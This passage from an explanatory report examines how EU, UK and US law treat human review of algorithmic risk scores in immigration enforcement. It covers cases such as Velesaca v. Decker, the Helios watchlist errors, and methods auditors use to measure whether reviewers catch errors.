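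Human review cannot take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation, state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". A provider (usually the developer) can exempt a system that performs only narrow tasks, such as checking whether a form is complete, but not one that profiles people. The tool used in Nassar's case would therefore be high-risk whether the officer spent 30 seconds or an hour reviewing it.

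The Act covers only AI, however, and the Commission does not count the rule-based engine in one of its examples as AI. A points system like the RCA might therefore fall outside the Act, while a trained model like the Hurricane Score would be covered. The GDPR applies to both, because even simple arithmetic by computer is automated processing. An agency could not avoid the AI Act by splitting a tool in two. If an AI system derives the risk indicators and a rule-based engine applies them to named travellers, the Commission treats the combination as high-risk.

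Article 14 sets out what human oversight of a high-risk system must involve. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
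- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

This covers information and authority well. It deals with motive only indirectly, through awareness of automation bias, and does not mention time. The Court of Justice's ruling on passenger data, by contrast, required enough staff to review the hits. Even if the provider of Nassar's tool explained its error rates and built a working reject button, the agency could still give the officer 100 cases a day.

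Laux and Ruschemeier trace this problem to how the Act divides responsibility. Only the provider has a duty to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias also depends on the workplace, which the deployer (the organisation using the system) controls. Another article requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. An agency that builds its own tool is both provider and deployer, so the division matters less in that case.

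Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. To show that an officer relied too much on a score, a regulator may need to know what the right decision would have been. The tenancy agreement proves that Nassar's record was wrong, but not that he would have attended his hearings.

### The two-person check

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition in a crowd. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

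The face-matching experiments give a rough idea of what is lost when a government uses this exception. In the study of 801 volunteers, people accepted 21% of the false matches in the strictest range of thresholds. If two reviewers made mistakes independently, both would accept only about 4% of them:

0.21 × 0.21 = 0.044

The volunteers also rejected about a third of the true matches, so two independent reviewers would both confirm only about 44% of those:

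0.667 × 0.667 = 0.444

The same lookalikes tend to fool different people, so a second reviewer would catch fewer errors, and lose fewer true matches, than if the two reviewers made mistakes independently. A government could argue that the lost matches make the second review disproportionate. That argument would be stronger for a suspect disappearing into a crowd than for a traveller at a border crossing, whose passport an officer can check instead.

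The two-person rule would not help Nassar in any case, because his dispute with the agency is about his risk and not his identity.

### When the EU rules will apply

None of the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation adopted in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as migration and border control. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. Systems already in use get longer, as do some large EU databases covered by the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*:

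| System | Date for compliance |
|---|---|
| Immigration tool first put into service on or after 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
| Public authority's tool already in service before that date | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| AI in the EU's large-scale IT systems, in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

An agency therefore has a reason to introduce a tool like Nassar's in November 2027 instead of January 2028, because it would gain more than two and a half years to comply. Any AI in ETIAS, one of the large-scale systems, will have until the end of 2030, but only if ETIAS starts operating before 2 August 2027.

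### The US test of "a principal basis"

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under the memo, AI counts as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety (quoted in FedScoop, *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, 2026). Certain uses, including many in law enforcement and biometrics, are presumed to meet this definition, but agency officials can decide that a particular tool does not.

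The decision matters because high-impact AI requires safeguards including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe and an appeal process. Froude notes that an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

An agency can argue that a tool falls outside the definition by describing its output narrowly, as an address or an alert, and treating the arrest as the decision that affects someone's rights. Because an officer reviews the output and gathers her own evidence before any arrest, the agency can conclude that her findings, not the software's output, are the principal basis for that decision. It can make this argument even if it admits that the software influenced her.

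The argument would be weak in Nassar's case. The software recommended the decision that affected his rights, and the officer looked at nothing else. The memo also refers to "a" rather than "the" principal basis, so a decision can have several. DHS's practice supports a broad reading, since it labelled the Hurricane Score high-impact, according to FedScoop, even though officers were supposed to weigh it with many other factors.

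The agency would be in a better position if officers routinely read the file, interviewed the person and recorded their own reasons. This table compares Nassar's case with one in which the officer does more work but reaches the same decision:

| Test | What it classifies | 30 seconds, file unopened | 20 minutes, file read carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision | Probably solely automated | Probably not, unless producing the score was itself the decision |
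| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | A decision | Probably no meaningful human involvement | Probably meaningful |
| EU AI Act | A system, by its purpose | High-risk, if the tool counts as AI | High-risk, if the tool counts as AI |
| US memo M-25-21 | A use of AI, by the role of its output | Probably high-impact if officers usually work this way | Open to argument if officers usually work this way |

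### How DHS classified ELITE and the towers

In January 2026, DHS listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". ELITE was among the 46. DHS said that ELITE's outputs were only standardised addresses and "do not serve as a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects. It did not class the surveillance towers as high-impact either, because their AI only alerts agents to objects.

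Froude objects that an agency can use this reasoning for any tool as long as a human technically makes the final call. For the towers, Froude also identifies a decision that comes before the arrest, which is where to send agents. The alert determines this, and even an encounter with agents can significantly affect a migrant's rights and safety.

The best argument for DHS is that the word "principal" must exclude some uses of software. Software that searches files or sorts records contributes to nearly every arrest. If any influence were enough, agencies would have to carry out impact assessments and set up appeals for ordinary search tools, which would leave less time for overseeing dangerous ones. If a judge has ordered a man's removal and ELITE extracts his address from a badly scanned warrant, the removal order is the reason for the arrest, and without ELITE an officer would have copied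 the same address by hand. Similarly, a tower alert gives an agent a reason to look at a place but no legal ground to arrest anyone there.

One way to judge these claims is to ask what the officer would have done without the output. The officer with the removal order would have gone to the same address. An officer who picked a neighbourhood from ELITE's map would probably have gone somewhere else without it and questioned different people. DHS's reading is therefore reasonable when officers use ELITE to copy an address, but unconvincing when they use it to choose where to make arrests. It is also weak for the towers when agents would not have gone to a location without an alert.

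In Europe, the towers would count as high-risk. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include surveillance towers that detect people and trigger a patrol, because that is their purpose. The AI Act's list may not cover ELITE at all, because an address score does not estimate a risk that the person poses.

Once DHS exempts a tool, outsiders may also learn less about it. In July 2026, CBP stopped classifying a mobile identity tool for travellers as high-impact. It gave no reason, and it deleted what it had published about the tool's safeguards. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

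High-impact status doesn't guarantee that the safeguards exist. DHS classified Mobile Fortify as high-impact. ICE had been using the app since May 2025, but in January 2026 it still had not finished its impact assessment or set up a fail-safe or an appeal process. The memo required agencies to stop using high-impact tools that did not meet its minimum practices by 3 April 2026. DHS did not publish its updated inventory until July.

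### Ben Green's argument that oversight rules legitimise flawed tools

Green, who examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, argues that such policies can make matters worse even when agencies comply with them, so closing these loopholes would not resolve his objection.

He starts from the premise that governments want the benefits of algorithms but recognise the dangers, and that these policies treat a human overseer as the safeguard that makes a risky tool acceptable. This describes the US test well if an agency can use human review to avoid other duties. It fits the AI Act less well, because the Act also requires accuracy and risk management, and adding a reviewer does not exempt a provider from either.

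Green then argues that people cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. The evidence on ICE's risk scores and on face matching largely supports him. But people do better at some tasks than others. A passenger analyst can easily dismiss a hit when the dates of birth differ, and the Dane County judges imposed unnecessary cash bail less often than the tool would have. A defender of oversight could therefore accept most of Green's evidence and conclude that agencies should give reviewers only tasks they can do well. Green would still want an agency to prove that its reviewers can do those tasks well before relying on them.

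He then argues that ineffective oversight gives everyone a false sense of security, so officials adopt tools they would otherwise have had to justify or reject, and nobody fixes the underlying faults. DHS's decision on ELITE is unusually direct evidence for this, because the department cited officers' review as a reason to exempt the tool from other safeguards. But ICE's use of Mobile Fortify suggests that the agency is willing to use a tool before the required safeguards are in place, so it might have adopted ELITE without any promise of human review.

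Whether an oversight rule does harm depends on what the agency would have done without it. Suppose officers working without software wrongly detain 60 of every 1,000 people. A new tool wrongly recommends detention for 100, and officers who review its recommendations catch 20 of those errors, leaving 80 wrongful detentions. If the agency would otherwise have followed the tool automatically, the rule prevents 20 wrongful detentions. If the agency would not have used the tool without the rule, the rule causes 20 more, because 80 people are wrongly detained instead of 60.

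Green's last concern is accountability. If Nassar sues, the agency can blame the officer for not opening the file, and the vendor can say that its software only made a recommendation. Neither has to explain why the tool treated a missing address as a sign of risk or why the officer had so many cases. A named officer may at least give a court someone to question, and her answers may expose the workload, but only if the case reaches a court and the inquiry looks beyond her own conduct.

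He proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way of regulating these tools. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any human review it proposes will work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Nassar's agency might have to run a trial to see whether officers with their normal caseload catch planted errors. If they missed most of them, the agency could not present their review as a safeguard.

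Democratic approval may protect people less in immigration enforcement than in other areas of government. Most of the people these tools assess cannot vote, and voters who want more detention may approve a tool because it is harsh. Evidence of its error rate would not necessarily change their minds, but it would give courts and inspectors something specific to examine. Green's proposal also leaves open what happens after approval. An agency could pass the test with officers reviewing 20 cases a day and later assign them 100, so it would have to repeat the test whenever working conditions changed.

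## How affected people can challenge a score or correct a record

People know their own lives, so they can sometimes catch mistakes that no reviewer would find. Luis Ortega, the invented man whose file wrongly shows a missed appointment, knows he attended. To act on this, he would have to learn that ICE had scored him, see that the appointment counted against him, reach someone who could change his supervision, and get the entry corrected. If any of these steps fails, the mistake may remain.

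Suppose 1,000 people have wrong scores and 200 of them learn that software scored them. Half of those see what went into the score, and half of that group reach someone who can change it. Officials then correct the record in four out of five cases:

1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 40

If records contain 1,000 mistakes, and only 50 challenges reach a decision-maker, with 80% leading to a correction, 960 mistakes remain. An agency that looked only at those 50 challenges would see few errors and a high correction rate.

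### Finding out about the tool

The Home Office does not tell people when it uses IPIC on their cases. UK law requires it to tell people about solely automated decisions, but this does not help them if the department regards a caseworker's review as meaningful. They receive an official's decision and have no particular reason to ask whether software was involved.

Even people who can see the technology may not know what it records. Computer Weekly reported that the ICO found the Home Office had not clearly told people in its GPS tagging pilot what data it collected, how it would use them, how long it would keep them or who would receive them. The ICO ordered the department to update this information. Someone who doesn't know that officials may treat a dead battery as a breach of bail has little reason to report the fault and keep proof of it.

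### Seeing the score and the reasons

ICE gave detainees a basic form stating only that it had decided to detain them. ICE did not give them their RCA risk levels or the tool's recommendation, a lawyer at the New York Civil Liberties Union told The Intercept in 2020.

Immigration judges have generally had to decide without the results too. In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, a 2020 opinion in a lawsuit against ICE's New York office, the federal judge Alvin Hellerstein explained that an immigration judge may use any information that is available or that either side presents. But a detainee cannot present a score she has never seen, so the immigration judge is unlikely to learn of it unless ICE submits it.

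This secrecy most harms people whom the software rated low-risk. From June 2017 to September 2019, the New York office ordered detention without bond in 310 of the 322 cases in which the RCA had found a low flight risk and a low danger to the public. If those detainees had known about the government's own assessment, each could have told a judge that it supported release.

For other detainees, showing the judge only the level could make things worse. If a high flight risk level was based on a recent entry date, the judge could misread it as evidence that the person was likely to abscond, just as a supervisor who did not know the scoring rules could. The judge therefore also needs to see the facts behind the level.

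In *Risk Assessment Tools*, Chugh (2022) proposes that immigration judges, instead of ICE officials, run a reformed tool that uses factors affecting whether people return to court. This would let a detainee correct a wrong entry during the hearing, but not before it. The tool would still need evidence that its factors predict attendance.

### Reaching someone who can change the result

Because DHS listed the Hurricane Score as offering no individual appeal, Ortega could only ask his officer to reconsider the ankle monitor.

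Someone in ICE detention who is eligible for bond has a better, though slow, route: asking an immigration judge to make a new custody decision. ICE has no internal process for challenging the RCA's recommendation or its own custody decision, according to the NYCLU's lawyer. According to the lawsuit against the New York office, judges released about 40% of people on bond after a substantive hearing. This suggests that many people ICE had refused to release had a good case, although the judges may also have seen documents that the ICE officers had not.

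The delay can be long enough for someone to lose a job or a home. ICE arrested Jose Velesaca, one of the two named plaintiffs, on 30 January 2020. He had a bond hearing 34 days later, and the judge refused to release him because of his drink-driving history. The other plaintiff, Abraham Uzategui, first saw a judge two weeks after his arrest. He then had until 9 April, 51 days after the arrest, to consult a lawyer and prepare a bond application.

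Federal courts offer little help to someone challenging a single decision, because the law bars them from reviewing ICE's discretionary judgment about whether to release that person. But they can review whether ICE exercised any discretion at all. Velesaca's lawyers therefore had to show a pattern across thousands of cases, and they needed ICE's data to do it.

### Velesaca v. Decker

In July 2018, the NYCLU requested records about the RCA and ICE's custody decisions. After hearing almost nothing from the agency, it had to file a separate lawsuit that December to get the data.

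In February 2020, the NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, filed the case now called *Velesaca v. Decker*. They claimed that since mid-2017 ICE's New York office had followed an unannounced "no-release policy" of detaining virtually everyone it arrested, without considering whether each person was dangerous or likely to flee. ICE denied that the policy existed but did not argue that such a policy would be lawful.

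The records showed that about 29% of people were granted release or bond before 6 June 2017, and about 2% afterwards. ICE replied that 2,108 of its 2,477 New York arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with convictions or pending charges, and that more released people nationwide were missing their hearings. ICE did not claim that either figure had changed sharply around 2017, though both could be good reasons to detain more people. Hellerstein also noted that arrests of people without a criminal background had risen.

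He concluded that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed. On 31 March 2020, he issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the office from applying stricter release practices than it had used before June 2017. He reasoned that a later hearing before an immigration judge was not an adequate remedy because it could not undo the weeks someone had already spent in detention.

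According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, the judge denied ICE's request to modify the order, and ICE appealed but withdrew the appeal in October 2020. That December, the plaintiffs asked the judge to enforce the injunction, alleging in The Bronx Defenders' *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* that ICE had kept the policy in place. The two sides negotiated during 2021.

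They settled in March 2022. ICE still did not concede that it had ever had a no-release policy. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022), the New York office agreed for three years to:

- decide each eligible person's case individually, normally within 48 hours of arrest, and adopt no blanket policy of refusing release;
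- inform the person of the decision orally and in writing;
- complete a worksheet noting the main considerations behind every decision;
- consider disabilities and, when setting bond, what the person could afford;
- train its officers and remind them that they could release people or set bond even though the RCA could no longer recommend only those outcomes.

The reminder to officers read, "The RCA is not the final decisionmaker". The settlement did not guarantee detainees' release or require ICE to show them their scores. The plaintiffs' lawyers received the worksheets every month and detailed RCA data every quarter, including the scores, the recommendation and whether the officer and supervisor agreed with it. A protective order limited the use and sharing of this confidential information. The lawyers could use the worksheets as evidence that ICE was breaking the settlement, but could not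 ask the court to overturn an individual officer's judgment.

These terms removed one of the RCA's nudges, because officers now had to write something whether they detained or released a person. They hardly changed the results. According to Newsday, ICE released 0.8% of people and set bond for 0.4% between the settlement and February 2025. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* summarises the plaintiffs' claim that the office released one person and offered nobody bond between January 2024 and February 2025.

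Hellerstein ruled in 2025 that ICE was violating the settlement and that the office had not changed "in any measurable way". He ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by one day for each day of noncompliance (The Bronx Defenders, *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*).

Release rates alone cannot show which detainees ICE should have released. But President Biden was in office for nearly all of the period after the settlement, so the practice outlasted the administration under which it began. Written reasons, training and reminders appear to have little effect when an office has already decided on an outcome. The monitoring at least let the lawyers see this in the figures without filing another records request.

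The settlement covers only people whom ICE holds under the ordinary detention law. Under the July 2025 mandatory detention policy, ICE treats many people as subject to a different law. A New Yorker in that group would have to establish that ICE had used the wrong law before she could benefit from the settlement.

### Why an officer may be unable to fix a wrong record

A successful challenge to a decision may leave the faulty record in place. An example comes from the UK border, where the Home Office replaced an older system with a watchlist system called Helios on 2 October 2024. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reprimanded the department over the change on 25 November 2026.

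Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected mistakes in real time. Helios draws on records that other parts of the Home Office still own, so its users could not amend them and had to ask the owner to do so. But the Home Office launched Helios without a dedicated system for reporting errors, and it told staff not to include personal information in their reports. This made it virtually impossible to tell the owner which person's record was wrong, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026).

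In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the team that had handled them under the old system. That team could no longer change the records. The Home Office acknowledged that other staff may not have reported errors at all because they did not know how.

The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system on 25 October 2025, more than a year after the launch. By March 2026, officers had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. Officers averaged over 40 reports a day, compared with about 9 a day in the first ten days of Helios. Some of the increase may reflect a backlog, but it suggests that many errors had gone unreported.

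An officer may be able to overrule a wrong flag but not correct the record behind it, as in this invented case. The Home Office refused Amina Yusuf a visa in 2021, and she won her appeal in 2023, but the source record still shows only the refusal. When she lands in November 2024, Helios flags her. An officer reads the appeal decision, spends two hours confirming it and lets her in. He can't edit the record or name her in an error report, so in January a different officer sees the same flag and holds her again.

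Other systems may also have copied the refusal before anyone corrected it. If one of them used it to calculate a score, that score could remain too high until someone recalculated it.

The Home Office had sensible reasons to limit who could edit records. A careless or corrupt officer with editing rights could delete a genuine warning, and correcting an entry once at its source should fix it in every system that reads the source directly. The department could have kept this limit and still let Yusuf's officer attach a note saying that he had seen proof of her successful appeal, so that the next officer would know what to check.

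Nobody knows how many people were wrongly held because of these errors. The ICO states at the top of its announcement that inaccurate information led to wrongful detention for extra checks, but its detailed findings describe this only as a potential result. By February 2025 the Home Office knew of about 800 cases of travellers being delayed during further checks, and by 21 March 2025 it had received around 500 complaints since the launch. It could not say how many of either involved wrong data, according to EIN's *Home Office reprimanded over data failings that risked wrongful detention*. It had also not told affected people about the problem, so someone like Yusuf might not have realised that she had a record to correct.

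The ICO found that the Home Office had broken its legal duties to keep personal data accurate, take reasonable steps to correct errors without delay, and build suitable safeguards into the system. It considered the breaches more serious because the data were sensitive and mistakes could lead to prolonged detention and distress. It judged a reprimand proportionate given the department's later improvements, but said the permanent replacement for the temporary system must allow staff to correct errors without delay.

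Home Office systems other than Helios have faulty records too. The ICO has also opened an investigation into two databases used by caseworkers and border staff, after reports of errors affecting more than 76,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog to investigate country's troubled immigration IT systems*.

### Weighing secrecy against partial disclosure

The Home Office argues that people would game IPIC if they knew more about it. This risk depends on which scored factors people can change. Nobody can change when they entered a country, so disclosing the RCA's points for recent entry would not have helped anyone lower their score honestly. But it would have shown detainees and judges that the score partly reflected enforcement priorities.

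An address is easier to manipulate. If people knew that a settled address lowered their flight risk score, some might invent one, although an officer could ask for a lease. Others might move in with relatives. ICE should welcome these moves if stable housing helps people attend hearings. But if people with stable housing tend to attend more reliably for other reasons, an address would become a worse predictor of attendance once people moved to lower their scores.

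None of this is a strong reason to withhold the facts in someone's own file from them. Telling Ortega that his record lists a missed appointment in March gives him a chance to correct the entry, and it doesn't reveal how many points the entry added to his score.

Security can justify more secrecy. A watchlist entry may come from an informant, and telling a suspect about it could expose the source or an investigation. But an agency does not have to choose between publishing everything and showing nothing, because different people need different information:

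| Who receives it | What they need | What they could catch | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affected person | The result and the facts recorded about them | False or outdated entries | Some facts could expose a source |
| Their lawyer, under a protective order | Those facts and the scoring rules | Rules that the agency applied wrongly | The order may prevent the lawyer from discussing everything with the client |
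| An immigration judge | The score and the reasons for it | Detention that the facts do not justify | The score may sway the judge even if it is inaccurate |
| Auditors, or lawyers monitoring many cases | Scores, decisions and outcomes across cases | Patterns such as a no-release policy | They may miss a false entry that looks plausible |

The data that the *Velesaca* lawyers received fit the last row. They showed that the New York office released almost nobody, but a lawyer reading a spreadsheet would not know that a particular detainee had attended an appointment recorded as missed. Disclosure to lawyers or auditors therefore cannot replace telling people what their own records contain.

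Some secrets also matter less after officers have acted. Warning a suspect about a watchlist hit before she travels could let her escape. Once officers have stopped and questioned her at the airport, she already knows that something in their records concerns her, so telling her which fact to dispute is less risky, unless it would expose a source.

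## How inspectors and auditors test whether review works

Luis Ortega could recognise the false entry in his own file, but measuring how often officers catch such entries requires comparing many files. The DHS inspector general has the access to do this, and reported on the RCA in 2015 and 2024. The 2024 report closely examined cases in which officers released people despite the tool's recommendation to detain them, which happened with about 3.5% of such recommendations.

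### The 2024 audit of the RCA

The inspector general published the later audit on 12 June 2024. According to HSToday, ICE had not completed an assessment for 79,977 of the 244,376 people it detained in fiscal year 2023, or 33%. The year before, the share was 43%. Officers therefore had no recommendation to review in roughly 209,000 cases over the two years.

In 2023, the Newark and New York field offices completed every assessment, while Houston completed 31%, Seattle 29% and Denver 25%. Officers in San Antonio, where completion was high, understood that everyone in custody needed an assessment, but officers in Houston said each office had the authority to "do things their way".

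A high completion rate is poor evidence of careful review. The New York office had one of the highest completion rates in the country, but it was releasing almost nobody, and a federal judge later ruled that it was violating the *Velesaca* settlement.

The inspectors also looked at overrides. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the RCA recommended for detention. They reviewed a statistical sample of 266 of these releases and judged the written justification inadequate in 190, or 71%. NTD's *Federal Watchdog Outlines Raft of Problems With Immigration Enforcement* describes one record in which the officer wrote only that the person was being released. If the sample was representative, about 8,400 of the releases lacked an adequate explanation.

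That finding is about how well officers documented their decisions, not whether the decisions were right. An officer who wrote only "released" may have been right to release a seriously ill man, and a careful paragraph may explain a wrong decision. The inspectors reported that 11,608 of the people released had a high flight risk level and 328 had a high public safety level. The 2015 rules gave many people a high flight risk level for their entry date alone. If ICE was still using those rules in 2022, many of the 11,608 may have been recent arrivals with nothing more serious in the software's records.

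The office ICE had assigned to oversee the RCA process disbanded in January 2017, and ICE did not reassign the job. So nobody was formally in charge when ICE removed the release recommendation five months later.

The inspector general asked ICE to give an office this responsibility and to adopt a formal policy on when officers must complete an assessment and how they should document their reasons. ICE agreed to both and expected to finish by 29 November 2024. The inspector general has since closed the policy recommendation, but the one about the office is still open. ICE may therefore have written rules for the RCA but no office responsible for checking that officers follow them.

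### When auditors check only departures from the tool

HSToday describes a sample of cases in which ICE released people against the RCA's advice, but no matching sample of the 327,724 cases in which the RCA recommended detention and ICE did not release the person. The inspectors would have found those cases harder to assess in the same way, because ICE requires written reasons only from officers who disagree with the RCA, so most of those files probably contain none.

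The audit could discourage officers from releasing people. Inspectors are unlikely to ask an officer why she detained someone as advised, but if she releases someone, they may check her explanation, and most of the explanations in the audit's sample failed. She might respond by writing better explanations, as the inspectors wanted, or by releasing fewer people, which is less work and would also reduce the number of inadequate explanations.

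It was reasonable for the inspectors to start with releases. There were few of them, and if someone with a high public safety level is released and hurts someone, the public will want to know why. But even a low error rate among the detentions would affect more people. If the inspectors had also reread 266 detention files and found that 13 of the detentions, or about 5%, rested on a factual mistake or a misapplied rule, the same rate across 327,724 cases would mean about 16,000 unjustified detentions. That would be more than all the releases against advice. With a sample of 266, the true number could be anywhere from about 7,500 to 24,500.

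At an hour per file, one auditor could read a sample of 266 files in only about seven weeks. The auditor would have to reconstruct each decision without the officer's reasons, unless ICE required a short explanation for detentions too, as the *Velesaca* settlement did in New York.

The UK's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI) reviewed the Home Office's visa decisions in 2017, when officials still used the red, amber and green streaming tool. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* included a recommendation about the Home Office's quality checks, which took no account of "confirmation bias" when the tool rated an application green and the official granted it. An official who expects a green application to be sound may stop looking for signs that it isn't, and a manager who checks only surprising decisions won't catch this.

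The Home Office now uses a different tool, the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), which sorts visa applications into complex and non-complex. An earlier inspection, ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations*, concluded that the new routing appeared to comply with equality law. That conclusion does not show how well officials check the applications they receive. According to ICIBI's *An inspection of overstayers* (2026), managers reviewed every refusal of a student visa and a sample of at least three decisions a month from each official. Junior officials had to decide 45 to 60 student applications a day, or around 1,000 a month, so three checks covered about 0.3% of their work. Some of these officials felt that senior managers expected them to grant every non-complex application.

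Granting a non-complex application was therefore both the easiest decision and the one managers were least likely to check. The Home Office told the inspectors that it has since changed the system, so that managers now review some grants and no longer review every refusal.

Applicants' complaints expose wrong refusals, but they cannot make up for missing checks on grants, because applicants don't complain about receiving a visa. Between January 2024 and June 2025, the Home Office overturned 4,229 refusals of applications from abroad after an administrative review, in which officials look for casework errors. But most of these reviews now take so long that they are no longer an efficient way to correct mistakes, according to ICIBI's *An inspection of administrative reviews*.

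### Why an override rate says little

ICE's releases against advice in 2022 and 2023 correspond to about 35 overrides per 1,000 recommendations. Two reviewers with this override rate could do work of very different quality. Suppose each receives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. If there are only two possible decisions, each override either corrects a wrong recommendation or replaces a right one with an error.

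One reviewer picks his 35 overrides at random. On average, 3.5 of them correct a wrong recommendation and 31.5 spoil a right one. The number of errors left is:

(100 - 3.5) + 31.5 = 128

The other reads the files. Of her 35 overrides, 30 correct a wrong recommendation and 5 spoil a right one:

(100 - 30) + 5 = 75

The difference shows up in the error-catch rate and in the mistaken-override rate, which is the share of right recommendations that a reviewer overrides.

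| | Random reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Error-catch rate | 3.5 / 100 = 3.5% | 30 / 100 = 30% |
| Mistaken-override rate | 31.5 / 900 = 3.5% | 5 / 900 = 0.6% |
| Errors left | 128 | 75 |

Without any review there would have been 100 errors, so the random reviewer made matters worse. Let W be the number of wrong recommendations, R the number of right ones, c the error-catch rate and m the mistaken-override rate. Review reduces the total number of errors only when:

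W × c > R × m

As a tool improves, its reviewers have to become more selective to avoid creating more errors than they correct. With 100 wrong recommendations and 900 right ones, review reduces errors only if the error-catch rate is more than 9 times the mistaken-override rate. If better software made only 10 mistakes per 1,000, the error-catch rate would have to be more than 99 times as high. The careful reviewer's is 54 times as high, so with the better software she would correct 3 errors and create 5.5.

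This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. An agency that considers wrongful detention worse than wrongful release would weight them differently but would still need both rates.

### Ways to measure what reviewers catch

Calculating either rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. An auditor could plant cases with known answers in officers' normal work. For example, she could build files like Ortega's, in which the record lists a missed appointment but the sign-in sheet shows that he attended. Over several months, she would add 200 such files and 200 with correct recommendations to the queue, withdrawing each one before the decision takes effect. If officers correct 60 of the 200 wrong recommendations, their error-catch rate is 30%, give or take about 6 percentage points.

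The result of a test with planted files depends heavily on which errors the auditor plants. People in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught mistyped figures far more often than figures that broke a rule, so a test made up of typing errors would overstate how well officers catch errors. Planted files also cannot test whether an officer makes enquiries, because the officer cannot phone an invented person or his lawyer. And if wrong recommendations suddenly become common, officers may become more alert than usual. Face recognition is easier to test this way, because an auditor can use photographs of people whose identities she already knows.

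Another method is to have officers record a decision before they see the software's recommendation. This would show an auditor how many decisions the recommendation changes, although judging first did little to improve accuracy in the face-matching experiments. For example, suppose the RCA recommends detention in 1,000 cases, and officers would release 120 of these people before seeing the recommendation but only 40 of them afterward. The auditor can then read the files of the 80 people whose decisions changed to find out whether the changes were corrections or mistakes.

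This takes time that officers may not have. DHS OIG's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015) reported that the RCA's questions already added 15 to 30 minutes to each interview. Also, when a tool nearly always gives the same advice, as the RCA did after June 2017, an officer could guess the answer before seeing it, so her first judgment would not really be independent.

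A trial that withholds the recommendation in randomly chosen cases, as the researchers did in Dane County, doesn't require anyone to decide the same case twice. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in releases from 3.5% to 5%, ICE would need about 2,800 cases with the recommendation and 2,800 without. At its 2022 and 2023 rate, ICE would complete that many assessments in about two weeks. Without a trial, researchers have to look for sudden changes in the software, as Hausman did.

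The objection to withholding the advice is that, if it is good, some people will get worse decisions by chance. That objection is weaker for a tool that nobody has shown to be accurate. ICE would also have to leave out cases in which the law dictates the decision. Those may be most cases since the mandatory detention policy of July 2025, so a trial today could show little about how the RCA influences officers.

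ICE failed to complete the risk assessment in about 209,000 cases, so officers decided them without a recommendation. Comparing these cases with the rest can't reliably show how the tool affects decisions, because they weren't chosen at random. Officers may have skipped the assessment for people they expected to remove within days, or in offices that were too busy. If officers released fewer people without the tool than with it, the kinds of cases they skipped could explain the difference.

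### Tracking what happens afterwards

The remaining test is to follow the people officers release and count how many miss a hearing or commit a crime. ICE collected such figures for its electronic monitoring programme, and they show how easily outcome data can mislead. Among people whose participation ended in a given year, the reported share who absconded fell from 10.8% in 2010 to 4.9% in 2012.

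In 2011, however, ICE began taking many compliant participants out of the programme before their cases had finished. It counted only what people did while they were enrolled, so nobody knew whether those who left early absconded later. They also swelled the total by which ICE divided the number of absconders. Leaving them out of the calculation changes the trend:

| Year | Left the programme | No longer required to take part | Absconded | Share of all who left | Share without those no longer required |
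|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 8,591 | 3,644 | 927 | 10.8% | 18.7% |
| 2011 | 12,268 | 6,462 | 982 | 8.0% | 16.9% |
| 2012 | 17,524 | 11,392 | 851 | 4.9% | 13.9% |

The rate still fell, but by about a quarter instead of more than half. Neither column shows how many people disappeared at any point before their cases were over, which is the figure an auditor would want. ICE told the inspectors that it had difficulty developing a way to measure this.

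UK visa officials told ICIBI that managers do not normally inform them when someone they gave a visa to overstays, and that they would find this information useful. The inspectors examined 100 visas whose holders had later received a notice for overstaying. Only five had a record of a quality check. In two of those five, the official had refused the visa and a manager had overturned the refusal.

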